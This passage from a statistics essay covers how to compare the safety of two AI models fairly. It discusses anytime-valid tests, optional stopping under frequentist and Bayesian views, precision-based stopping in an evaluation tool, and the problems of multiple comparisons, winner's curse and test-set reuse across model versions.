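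Their method can also declare that a system has passed, but only after the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. They prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass any earlier. The reliability of a pass depends on how well the auditor searched. Auditors who sampled evenly across known groups often passed systems that had a real weakness.

### What unlimited looks cost

Protecting against every possible stopping time reduces power. Suppose three quarters of discordant pairs truly go against A, and the evaluator can collect at most 19 discordant pairs. The figures below come from counting every possible sequence.

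| One-sided test | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Single exact test after 19 pairs | 3.2% | 67% |
| Multipliers 1.5 and 0.5, threshold 20 | 2.1% | 53% |
| Even mixture, threshold 20 | 1.7% | 41% |

The e-process does better in the second row than it usually would, because its bet happens to be the ideal one. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, found a similar pattern with 100 normally distributed observations. The fixed test had 91% power, a sequential test given the true effect had 79%, and one that had to estimate the effect as the data came in had 47%.

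When there is no maximum number of items, testing after every result requires more items. In Kotawala's simulations, the e-process needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items as a fixed McNemar test planned for 80% power. He also applied the stricter standard to a leaderboard and counted one more gap as unresolved. In that comparison, 1,680 discordant items favoured one model and 1,454 the other. His formula gives a final stake of about 79, far above the anytime-valid threshold of 20, although he writes that the data fail to cross it. The gap is unresolved only in the sense that the benchmark is slightly too small to detect a difference of that size reliably under the stricter test.

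Borderline results are the most likely to lose significance when a sequential test replaces the ordinary one. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* applies sequential tests to data from a study of patients' weight before and after treatment. For one treatment, the ordinary p-value was 0.0007, and the sequential tests also rejected the null hypothesis, sometimes before the last patient. For the other, the ordinary p-value was 0.035, and neither sequential test rejected the null hypothesis.

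However, a fair comparison of stopping rules has to count the items each rule saves as well as its power by a deadline. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* notes that any rule that stops early can be turned into one that waits until the deadline and gives the same verdict, with the same power. Judged only by that power, stopping early has no advantage over waiting, because its value lies in the items it saves.

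### Recovering the power with a fixed maximum

Much of the power loss comes from guarding against looks that will never happen, since a benchmark with 120 items allows no look after the 120th result. An evaluator who commits to a maximum number of items can recover most of the lost power in several ways.

The simplest option is to lower the threshold. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* finds that, for a fixed horizon in a simulated cancer trial, thresholds can be 40% to 52% lower than Ville's. Lowering the threshold also works for A and B. With at most 19 discordant pairs, the evaluator using multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 can use a stopping threshold of 11 instead of 20. The false-positive rate is then 4.9%, and power rises from 53% to 63%, close to the single test's 67%.

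Koning and van Meer go further and keep the fixed test. At every point they calculate the probability that it will end in a rejection, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true for the rest. If the plan for A and B was a one-sided exact test after 19 discordant pairs, the test would reject if 14 or more of them went against A. The probability of rejection starts at 3.2%, the test's false-positive rate. It is 19% at 6–1 and 66% at 11–2, where three of the last six pairs would be enough, and it reaches 100% at 14–5. Under the null hypothesis, the next result doesn't change this probability on average, so its expected value is 3.2% whenever the evaluator stops. At the end it agrees with the ordinary test, so no power is lost. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) identifies the same construction as the best e-process for a hard deadline.

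However, the evaluator can reject early only when the probability is exactly 100%, which never happens before the last observation if the data are normally distributed. Lower probabilities can still serve as significance levels. For example, an evaluator who has to stop at 11–2 can run a different test on fresh items at the 66% level, and the false-positive rate of the whole procedure remains 3.2%.

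Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, reject the null hypothesis as soon as the same probability passes a high threshold, such as 95%, an idea that goes back to a 1982 paper by Lan and colleagues. This allows real early stopping, but they have to run the underlying fixed test at a slightly stricter level, 4.75% instead of 5%. In their main example, the fixed test had 90% power, an ordinary e-process had 44%, and their method had 91%, with a maximum sample size about 2% larger. Their method typically needed 20% to 25% fewer observations when the null hypothesis was false. It would not have stopped the comparison of A and B early, since 66% is far below 95%.

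These methods end at a maximum number of items. If the fixed test does not reject by then, the probability is zero and later data cannot raise it, whereas an e-process at 9.1 can continue with new data. For a benchmark with a set number of items, a fixed maximum has no drawback and gives clearly better power. The open-ended e-process suits a leaderboard, or a team that expects to keep writing new items.

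### What breaks the guarantee

Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair, or worse than fair, given everything that came before it. Items in a non-random order can violate this condition. Suppose A and B are equally safe overall, but B is better on English requests and A on Hindi ones, and the English requests come first. If three quarters of the English discordant pairs go against A, the stake has a 53% chance of reaching 20 within the first 19 such pairs. The evaluator would then stop and declare B safer without seeing any Hindi requests. Shuffling the items beforehand prevents this.

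Related items can make the evidence look stronger than it is, even in random order. Ten rewordings of one trick that fools only A would multiply the stake by 58, although the gambler could nearly predict the last nine from the first. It is safer to average the results within each family of requests and place one bet per family. The same applies to repeated runs of one request. In one of the towel-folding comparisons of robot controllers, each controller's 50 trials used five starting positions ten times each, so the result may not hold for other starting positions.

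The evaluator must also fix each bet before seeing the result it applies to, though the bet can depend on earlier results, as it does in N-SCORE. At 11–2, the best λ in hindsight is 0.69, and choosing it afterwards would raise 21.6 to 31. An evaluator who recalculated the best λ at every look and stopped on reaching 20 would in effect be repeating an ordinary test with a threshold of about 2.45 standard errors. With enough data, that is certain to produce a false positive.

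Restarting the test has the same effect. An evaluator who discards a bad start and reports only the second attempt is like a gambler who loses a stake, begins again with 1, and doesn't count the loss. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues allow for late discoveries by dividing the initial stake among all possible starting points, so that the total never exceeds 1, whereas each unreported restart adds another stake of 1.

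## Whether Bayesian analysis makes the stopping rule irrelevant

Every correction for peeking depends on something outside the data, either what the evaluator planned or what would have happened if the results had been different. Many Bayesian statisticians think neither should matter. They would treat a split of 11–2 after 80 requests as the same evidence whether the evaluator had planned to stop there or had been waiting for a favorable result. Their critics reply that ignoring the stopping rule lets an experimenter mislead people on purpose. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides average a method's errors over different things.

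### The stopping rule principle

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes someone's beliefs before seeing the data. It multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of the data under each possible truth, and rescales the result to total 100%. The rescaled distribution is the *posterior*, which describes the person's beliefs updated by the data.

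For A and B, the unknown quantity is s, the share of discordant pairs in which only A fails. An evaluator who always collects exactly 13 discordant pairs can reach 11–2 in 78 different orders, so the likelihood is 78 × s¹¹(1 − s)². An evaluator who would have stopped at 7–0 cannot reach 11–2 through the 15 orders that begin with 7–0. That leaves 63 orders, so the likelihood is 63 × s¹¹(1 − s)². Rescaling removes the constants 78 and 63, so both evaluators get the same posterior.

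According to the *likelihood principle*, results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about the unknown quantity. This implies the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that the reason for stopping does not affect what the data show. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) credits the idea to the statistician George Barnard, who proposed it in the late 1940s because he did not want an experimenter's private intentions to affect the conclusions. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage recommended it to psychologists. They wrote that many psychologists would like to collect data until they had proved their point or "run out of time, money, or patience".

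Berger and Wolpert give an example to argue against the view that the stopping rule matters. A scientist has 100 observations whose average is 2 standard errors from zero. A statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and the scientist says they would have collected another 100. With two looks the threshold is 2.18, so the result is not significant and the scientist has to collect the second batch. Even if that brings the statistic to 2.2, the statistician will ask about a third batch, which the scientist would collect only if a grant came through. Whether the data already collected are significant then depends on whether the scientist gets the grant. Alpha spending mostly removes the problem with the grant, because each threshold depends only on the looks so far. But the scientist's earlier plans still matter, and Berger and Wolpert object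 to that too.

The principle applies only if the decision to stop carries no information beyond the data in the analysis. Suppose an evaluation ends after an hour, and harmful answers take longer to generate than refusals. The number of answers finished in that hour is then evidence about the failure rate, so the analysis has to include the timing.

### Sampling until the desired answer appears

In a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Armitage agreed that posteriors do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If an investigator deliberately kept collecting data until they were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

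His standard example uses a normally distributed measurement and a flat prior, which treats every possible true average as equally plausible. The 95% posterior interval is then the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the sample average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero will eventually get an interval that excludes zero. This happens even if the true average is zero, so the interval's coverage in that case is 0%.

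The philosopher Deborah Mayo has long defended Armitage's side. In *U-Phil blogging the likelihood principle new summary* (2012), she compares two results that are both 1.96 standard errors from zero after 169 observations. One experimenter had planned on 169 observations, and the other had kept sampling until the result reached 1.96. Under the likelihood principle, the results are equivalent. But if there is no real effect, the first procedure gives a false positive 5% of the time, while testing after each of 169 observations gives one about 40% of the time. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), Mayo argues that such error rates still matter after the experiment, because they affect how well the data support the conclusion.

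Savage answered Armitage with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Someone who wants to convince others that the urn is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. That takes three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of reaching that lead is 1 in 27, even with no limit on the number of draws. In general, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 10 in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1 in 10, which is the same kind of limit as Ville's inequality.

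The urn has only two possible states, and they are far apart. When the true value could be any number, Savage's limit holds only on average over the prior. He conceded that if the true value is very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince people that it is positive. He did not think this a serious problem, because someone with a broad prior was confident from the start that the value was not close to zero. David Cox replied that such a prior partly prejudges the question. It gives very little probability to a narrow band around zero, although the test is often run to find out whether the true value lies there.

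In the same discussion, Barnard still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but he thought it was relevant when checking data against a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. For example, if someone kept testing for extrasensory perception until the result was significant at 1 in 10,000, Barnard would consider how long it had taken.

### The posterior for A and B

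Suppose the evaluator uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of s from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The table gives the posterior probability that B is safer (s above 50%), along with a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. Here it compares the uniform prior with the hypothesis of no difference (s = 50%). The last column assumes even prior odds between those two hypotheses.

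| Requests completed | Split | Probability that B is safer | Bayes factor against no difference | Probability of a difference, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6–1 | 96.5% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 80 | 11–2 | 99.4% | 7.5 | 88% |
| 120 | 14–5 | 97.9% | 2.3 | 69% |

An evaluator who stopped as soon as B was 95% likely to be safer would have stopped at the first look. With a uniform prior, this 95% threshold is equivalent to a one-sided mid-p test at the 5% level, so peeking affects both in the same way. Whenever B is ahead, the posterior probability that A is safer is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value. After 120 requests, it is 2.1%, half of 0.041.

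If the models are equally safe, an evaluator who checks once, after 19 discordant pairs, will wrongly declare B safer 3.2% of the time. This rises to 9.4% with checks at the three looks and to 15.8% with a check after every discordant pair.

Averaging the errors over the prior gives a different result. Suppose the evaluator makes many comparisons, and the true share varies evenly from 0% to 100%, as the prior assumes. The rule with three looks then declares B safer in about 34% of comparisons, and A is safer in only 2% of those. This error rate is within the 5% the posterior allows, despite the peeking. It is so low because very few of the comparisons involve nearly equal models.

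A developer's comparisons may look nothing like that. Suppose each new version differs only slightly from the last, and the true shares are spread evenly between 45% and 55%. When the evaluator declares B safer under the same rule, A is actually safer 35% of the time, even though each posterior gave B at least a 95% chance of being safer. Peeking adds to this error, but most of it comes from the prior, since a single check after 19 discordant pairs would still be wrong 28% of the time. With the narrower prior, the evaluator would have given B only a 71% chance of being safer after the 11–2 split and would have continued the run.

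### Rouder's simulations and the reply

Psychologists revived the argument after simulations by Simmons and colleagues made optional stopping notorious. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, argued that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians as long as they interpret their results as Bayesians. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and picked out those whose posterior odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. Of these, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which is close to the posterior odds.

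He next let each simulated researcher keep collecting data until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or there were 25 observations. The odds still matched the truth, and they also did when the true effects varied and researchers stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, although that rule raised the false-positive rate of the ordinary test to 11.5%.

In all these simulations, Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. The agreement therefore holds on average over the prior, like the 2% for A and B. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) reran his experiment with a popular default test and a single true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With a fixed sample size, the posterior odds were somewhat inaccurate. When researchers could stop at 10 to 1, the odds at early stops were much too high on average. Other plausible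 effect sizes gave similar results.

Whether this matters depends on whether anyone believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald point out that default priors are mostly chosen for convenience. Applied to maize that normally grows to 2 metres, the prior in their default test would give a new fertilizer more than a 1 in 20 chance of adding 6 metres or more. They also asked several Bayesians who use a standard prior for coin-toss problems whether they would accept a bet that was favourable under that prior, and most said no.

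The uniform prior for A and B fails a similar check. It gives a 20% chance that at least nine in ten disagreements go the same way, and only a 10% chance that the split is between 45% and 55%. Few people would find those probabilities plausible when B is a light revision of A.

Rouder is right if the evaluator's prior accurately summarizes comparisons like this one. But Mayo and Armitage are right that the same procedure can often mislead when the true difference between the models has a particular value, and that the posterior does not reveal this. Their point usually matters more for a safety claim, because the developer chooses the prior, while regulators and customers who rely on the result will want to know how often the procedure would approve a model that is no better. An evaluator who wants to use a posterior threshold can estimate this by simulating the whole procedure, including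 the repeated looks at the data, at several fixed true differences, including zero and one where the model is slightly worse.

Even Rouder suggests that researchers state their stopping protocol before collecting data. Readers who accept the stopping rule principle may also want to know the protocol. Berger and Wolpert note that an experimenter who samples until zero is excluded may be doing so because zero is a real possibility, and a Bayesian could then reasonably give zero more weight in the prior.

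### Why the Bayes factor resists peeking

The Bayes factor against no difference uses the same uniform prior as the posterior probability that B is safer. Unlike that probability, it is an e-process, so if the models are equally safe, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. De Heide and Grünwald confirm that this bound holds for any Bayes factor whose null hypothesis is a single distribution, as it is here.

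The Bayes-factor rule makes far fewer false declarations than the posterior rule, even though a Bayes factor of 20 means a 95% probability that the models differ when starting from even odds. Suppose the evaluator checks after each of 19 discordant pairs and may declare either model safer. If the models are equally safe, the posterior rule makes a false declaration about 32% of the time, and the Bayes-factor rule 1.5% of the time. In the actual comparison, the Bayes factor was at most 7.5 across the three looks, so an evaluator using the Bayes-factor rule at those looks would not have declared a difference.

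The posterior probability that B is safer compares two possibilities, that B is safer and that A is, and omits the possibility that they are equally safe. Rouder gives an example with the same gap, in which the true effect is zero but the only hypotheses are a small positive effect and a small negative one. An analyst who keeps collecting data can then always reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the positive effect. Rouder concludes that posterior odds are only as useful as the models they compare.

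Including the hypothesis that the two models are equally safe makes the test stricter as data accumulate. Suppose 10,000 discordant pairs split 5,098 to 4,902, which is 1.96 standard errors from even. The posterior probability that B is safer is 97.5%, yet the Bayes factor is about 12 to 1 in favour of no difference, because most of the shares allowed by the uniform prior would have produced a far larger gap. To reach a Bayes factor of 20 against no difference, the result has to be about 3.2 standard errors from even after 100 pairs and 3.8 after 10,000. The threshold for the posterior probability stays at about 1.64 standard errors, so even if the models are equally safe, the result will eventually cross it by chance if testing continues.

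Not every Bayes factor offers this protection. If A and B had faced separate sets of requests, the null hypothesis would be that they share some unknown failure rate, and that hypothesis covers many distributions instead of one. De Heide and Grünwald say that the default Bayes factors for the resulting contingency tables cannot control false positives under optional stopping. Analyzing discordant pairs avoids this problem, which is another reason to give both models the same requests.

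The 5% limit also doesn't cover a conclusion that the models are equally safe. A 10–10 split gives a Bayes factor of 3.7 to 1 in favour of no difference, but an exact 95% interval for the share still runs from 27% to 73%. The Bayes factor favours equality largely because it compares equality with a prior that gives a lot of weight to huge differences. A developer who stopped once the Bayes factor favoured equality could easily overlook a moderate loss of safety, so a claim of no harm still needs a non-inferiority margin.

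### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. For A and B, the width of an ordinary interval for the gap depends on the number of requests, how often the models disagree and the size of the gap, but not on which model is ahead. Waiting for a narrow interval therefore favors neither model. In Armitage's example, by contrast, the experimenter waits for an interval that excludes zero. Given how often A and B disagree, though, a 95% interval 5 points wide would take about 940 requests.

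The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop, which Pilditch described in August 2026, decides when to stop based on how precise its estimates are. As results arrive, it calculates a 97% posterior interval for a model's average score on a task, and ends the task once the interval is less than 5 points wide. It also stops repeating an individual question once the estimate for that question is precise enough. If an interval has almost stopped shrinking, the tool stops even though the interval is still wider than the target.

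Pilditch justifies the Bayesian approach partly by the stopping rule principle, though he acknowledges that the principle does not strictly apply to the estimates for individual questions, whose priors depend on the data. Optstop avoids favouring one answer because its stopping rule depends on the width of the interval. The stopping rule principle cannot explain this, because it would equally permit stopping as soon as a model looked safe.

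Optstop would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs across nine test settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass/fail, graded categories and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. However, running each item once instead of ten times would have cut 90% of the runs, though often with less precision. Optstop would have cut more than 90% in four of the nine settings, but in none of the three with pass/fail scores.

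A separate simulation raises doubts about the intervals. Pilditch generated pass/fail results for 20, 50 or 100 items, with ten runs of each and no early stopping. The nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. He attributes the shortfall to finite-sample calibration, meaning the intervals are unreliable with limited data.

A better explanation for the figure is that the interval estimates the model's average success rate on the items tested, while the simulation checked whether it contained the average for the whole population of items. In this set-up, random variation in the choice of items adds as much variance as random variation in the answers, but the interval accounts only for the answers. It should therefore contain the population average about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found, and adding items would not raise this to 94%. The intervals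 may be adequate for reporting accuracy on the benchmark, but they are too narrow for claims about similar requests outside it.

### Rare failures and narrow intervals

When failures are rare, a rule that stops the evaluation once the estimate is precise can also stop it when the result looks favourable. Suppose an evaluator counts harmful answers, starts from a uniform prior for their rate, and stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. If the model gives no harmful answers, the run ends after 68 requests, but a harmful answer early on would prolong it. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests has a 50% chance of giving none in the first 68, and the evaluator would then stop without having seen one.

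Optstop has a safeguard against this. When the estimated score is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In the simpler calculation above, that would increase the clean run needed to stop from 68 requests to 348, and the 1% model would have only a 3% chance of a clean run that long. In Pilditch's own test on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, and stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. None of the nine main settings had scores low enough to trigger the safeguard, so their savings do not reflect the extra trials it requires.

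Optstop has no matching safeguard near 100%. Pilditch designed it to avoid missing rare successes at a difficult task, and he treats rare failures at a task the model can clearly do as less important. But if a refusal test counts refusals as successes, the rare failures are the harmful answers, which matter most. An evaluator using optstop for such a test should score each harmful answer as 1 and each refusal as 0, so that the extra caution applies when harmful answers are rare.

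## Changing the system and testing again on the same items

B complied with 13 of the 120 harmful requests, so its developer keeps working on it. The developer rewrites the safety instructions, runs the new version on the same 120 requests, compares it with B, changes the wording and tries again. After twenty versions, one has beaten B with a p-value below 0.05.

Even if all twenty comparisons followed a valid stopping rule, the result could still easily be luck. Alpha spending divides a 5% false-positive rate among the looks at one comparison, but the next version starts with a new 5%. An e-process that restarts at 1 for each version has the same problem.

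### Twenty tries with no real effect

Suppose that none of the versions is any better or worse than B. If the twenty tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some false positives would make the new version look worse, and the developer would ignore those. The chance that at least one version looked significantly better would be 40%.

Tests on the same items are not independent, however. The developer compares every version with the same results from B, so if B was unlucky on these requests, all twenty versions will tend to look better. Yang and Chen (2026) note in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that a shared comparator gives the comparisons a correlation of 0.5 even if the models' scores are unrelated. The correlation is higher if the new versions resemble one another more than they resemble B.

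The table shows the effect of this on 20 two-sided tests at the 5% level, using the normal approximation. The last column gives the number of requests needed to detect a 7.5-point gap with 80% power at the stricter threshold, compared with 219 for a single test.

| Correlation between comparisons | Chance of at least one false positive | Threshold that restores 5% | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
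| 0 | 64% | 3.02 | about 420 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.91 | about 390 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 2.5 | about 310 |

Correlation helps, but it is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Across all the questions pooled, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But the score they cared about weighted the two benchmarks equally, and 91% of its random variation came from GSM8K, which has far fewer questions. The versions also agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation between their scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the randomly sampled units.

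### The winner's curse

Picking the version with the best of several noisy scores also exaggerates how good that version is. Suppose all twenty versions have a true compliance rate of 10% on harmful requests. If their results on the 120 requests were independent, the best version would comply with about 6 on average, or 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best rate would be about 6.5%. This bias, called the *winner's curse*, can occur without any training on the test items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the model stays fixed while a researcher compares prompts, but the winning prompt's score is still biased because the same data were used to choose that prompt.

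Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this bias on 14 public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how much higher each sample's winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. Rescaled to the full number of tasks, the estimated exaggeration ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two largest estimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check the method, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Correcting for the estimated exaggeration reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

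On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the two tied leaders each scored 79.2%, and the correction for exaggeration was 0.9 points. Seven of the benchmark's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than that. Halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many tasks.

Tuning prompts produces the same bias on a smaller scale. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to tune prompts for eleven models on maths and law questions, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

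Much of that gap probably reflects real differences between the prompts. The reference gives almost equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so it is close to the score of an average prompt, which the best one should beat. The paper's tables allow a better comparison, with a procedure that picked a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, repeated ten times. The winner's original score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from that procedure. Even that difference may slightly overstate the effect of luck, because the procedure had less data for picking a good prompt.

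### Variants that nobody reports

Outsiders cannot correct for tries they don't know about. Yang and Chen cite a finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a leaderboard before one release, then published the best. Since the number of hidden variants and their correlation are usually unknown, Yang and Chen calculate how many variants could have been tested without undermining a published lead. In their examples, 27 correlated variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

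They then examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hidden variants mattered less than expected, because 391 of the gaps were not significant even if no developer had hidden any. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. It would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants under their main assumptions about correlation, but not with 27.

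The calculation assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. Xu and colleagues also exclude submissions made in response to earlier scores. Neither method covers a developer who rewrites instructions after every run.

### When each change depends on the last result

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows why feedback is harder to correct for. Suppose an attacker submits 100 random answer sheets to a true-or-false test of 120 questions and learns only each sheet's total score. The best sheet will typically score about 61%. The attacker then makes a new sheet by taking the majority answer to each question among the sheets that scored above half. Each of those sheets did slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The new sheet will score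 about 70%, though it would get only 50% on new questions.

Correcting for 101 attempts would not catch this, because the last score is more than four standard errors above 50% and the corrected threshold is about 3.5 standard errors. The correction covers only the sheets that the attacker submitted, but the last sheet depended on which of the first 100 had scored well. Different questions would have led to a different last sheet, and the number of possible sheets could be enormous.

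A developer who keeps and merges every wording change that lowered the failure count is doing something similar, without meaning to cheat. Reading the failures makes this even easier to do.

Even a large test set does not fully protect against overfitting through reuse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 items for training and 10,000 for checking. Each item has 10,000 variables, all unrelated to the label to be predicted. The analyst keeps variables that seem to predict the label in both sets and combines 500 of them. The combined predictor scores over 63% on the checking set but 50% on new data.

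### Correcting for a fixed list

If the developer writes down all twenty versions before testing any, standard corrections for multiple comparisons work. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% threshold by twenty, so each version needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. With 19 discordant pairs, an exact test would then require a split of 17–2, instead of 15–4 for a single comparison. Detecting a 7.5-point gap would take 418 requests.

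*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false positive within 5%, however the tests are correlated, and is never less powerful than Bonferroni. But the threshold for the best version is the same under both methods, so Holm's method helps only a developer who wants to claim that several versions are better.

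The *Romano–Wolf* method uses the correlation. It resamples the items, keeping the results of all twenty versions on each item together, and adjusts the results so that no version has a real advantage. The largest test statistic in each resample shows how extreme the luckiest version would be by chance. If the versions are very similar, the threshold can fall from about 3 to about 2.5, which saves roughly a quarter of the requests. But resampling works poorly with few discordant pairs, which is a drawback for small evaluations.

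### Budgets for a stream of versions

Developers seldom know how many versions they will try. One option is to give each successive test a smaller share of the 5%, with the shares shrinking fast enough that their total never exceeds 5%. If each share is inversely proportional to the square of the test's position, the first version gets 3%, the second 0.8%, the tenth 0.03% and the twentieth less than 0.01%. Later versions then have almost no chance of passing unless the improvement is very large.

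With *alpha investing*, each unsuccessful test uses up part of the budget and each significant result adds to it, so a developer whose ideas often work can continue indefinitely. This and other methods of *online false-discovery control* roughly limit the share of announced improvements that are false. That suits a team running hundreds of experiments, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to release one particular version, because that version's improvement could be one of the false ones.

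Budgets also depend on a condition that usually fails when the same items are reused. Alpha investing requires that a version that is no better has a chance of passing within its share of the budget, given all the earlier results. This holds if every version is tested on new items. With the same 120 requests, a developer who has learned from earlier scores can make a useless change that is very likely to pass, like the attacker's last answer sheet. Lowering the threshold slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

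### A final test on new items

The simplest remedy for adaptive changes is to withhold some items from the developer until the end. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is finished. The developer can use the original 120 requests freely and read every failure. It then chooses one version, and an evaluator compares that version with B on new requests, using an ordinary 5% test.

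This often needs fewer requests than a correction. The final test needs 219 new requests to detect a 7.5-point gap, so the whole project uses 339, compared with 418 for Bonferroni. Only B and the chosen version have to answer the new requests, so the project needs about 3,000 answers in total, compared with about 8,800 if B and all twenty versions answered 418 requests each. The main risk is that the first 120 requests are too few to identify the best version, in which case the final test may fail even though a better candidate existed.

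After a version fails the final test, its developer may be tempted to adjust it and try again on the same items. The developer can allow for this in advance by hiding everything except the verdict. Suppose the plan permits five attempts, each at the 1% level, and the evaluator reports only "fail" until one passes. A developer who reaches the third attempt can have received only one sequence of results, two failures. The third version therefore cannot depend on any other information about the final items, and adding up the five levels gives a valid limit of 5% on the chance of a false pass. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of argument, counting the different messages an analyst could have received, to show that limited feedback protects a test set.

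Each attempt would then need 326 requests for 80% power, instead of 219. The protection disappears if the evaluator also gives the developer the score or a list of failed requests.

### Releasing less information

Dwork and colleagues proposed a more flexible method called *Thresholdout*, which lets an analyst query a hidden test set many times. When the analyst submits a model, the method compares its average score on the training items with its average on the hidden ones. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training score and learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the hidden score with random noise added, and the method gives only a limited number of these noisy answers. The noise limits any single item's influence on the answers. In the experiment with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

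This method suits large test sets. Under the published theorem, even with the smallest possible budget, it takes about 1.1 million items to guarantee with 95% probability that the answers for twenty submissions are all within 10 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant to be used directly, and their own experiment used a much looser setting with a threshold of 4 points. With 120 requests in each set and a 10% failure rate, two sets' scores would differ by more than 4 points by chance about 30% of the time.

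Blum and Hardt's own method, the *Ladder*, is simpler. A competitor sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so an attacker cannot tell which of the failed answer sheets were slightly better than chance. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so the restriction did little harm to honest competitors.

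The Ladder's formal guarantee is no use on a small evaluation, because with 120 items and twenty submissions it allows an error of more than 60 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor controls, and that halving the permitted error requires eight times as many items.

The rule may still be a sensible habit. Its practical form sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, which was 3.6 points for A and B. A developer following it would ignore any new version that didn't prevent at least five more failures out of 120. This discourages chasing noise, but a version with no advantage would still pass about 15% of the time, so the chosen version would need a final test.

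### Fixing each choice before the next batch

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, a November 2026 experiment with AI analysts, tested another way to learn from data without losing its value as evidence. The treatment had no effect. Across all eleven models, the false-positive rate was 11.1% when the models searched on the complete data and 6.8% when they had to commit to a method for each batch before seeing it.

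The rate was already 7.5% on the models' first attempts, made before they saw any results, so locking the choices removed the increase caused by searching but not the existing excess over 5%. The order of events mattered, because when the researchers applied all the methods proposed under the locked procedure to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

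The locked procedure uses every batch in the final estimate, which is an advantage over setting data aside. In a related test with a real effect, an agent following the rule produced confidence intervals 17% to 19% narrower than those from a search that reserved three of the ten batches for choosing a method.

AI evaluators can copy only part of this. The analysts could average across batches because they were changing only how they estimated one fixed quantity, whereas a developer who changes the instructions changes the quantity itself. If the evaluator divides the 120 requests into six batches of 20 and tests a new version on each, every version gets an unbiased score because the developer had not seen its batch. But the last version's score comes from only 20 requests, and averaging the six scores measures the average performance of all six versions, when the developer intends to release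 only one.

### Whether reuse does as much harm as theory suggests

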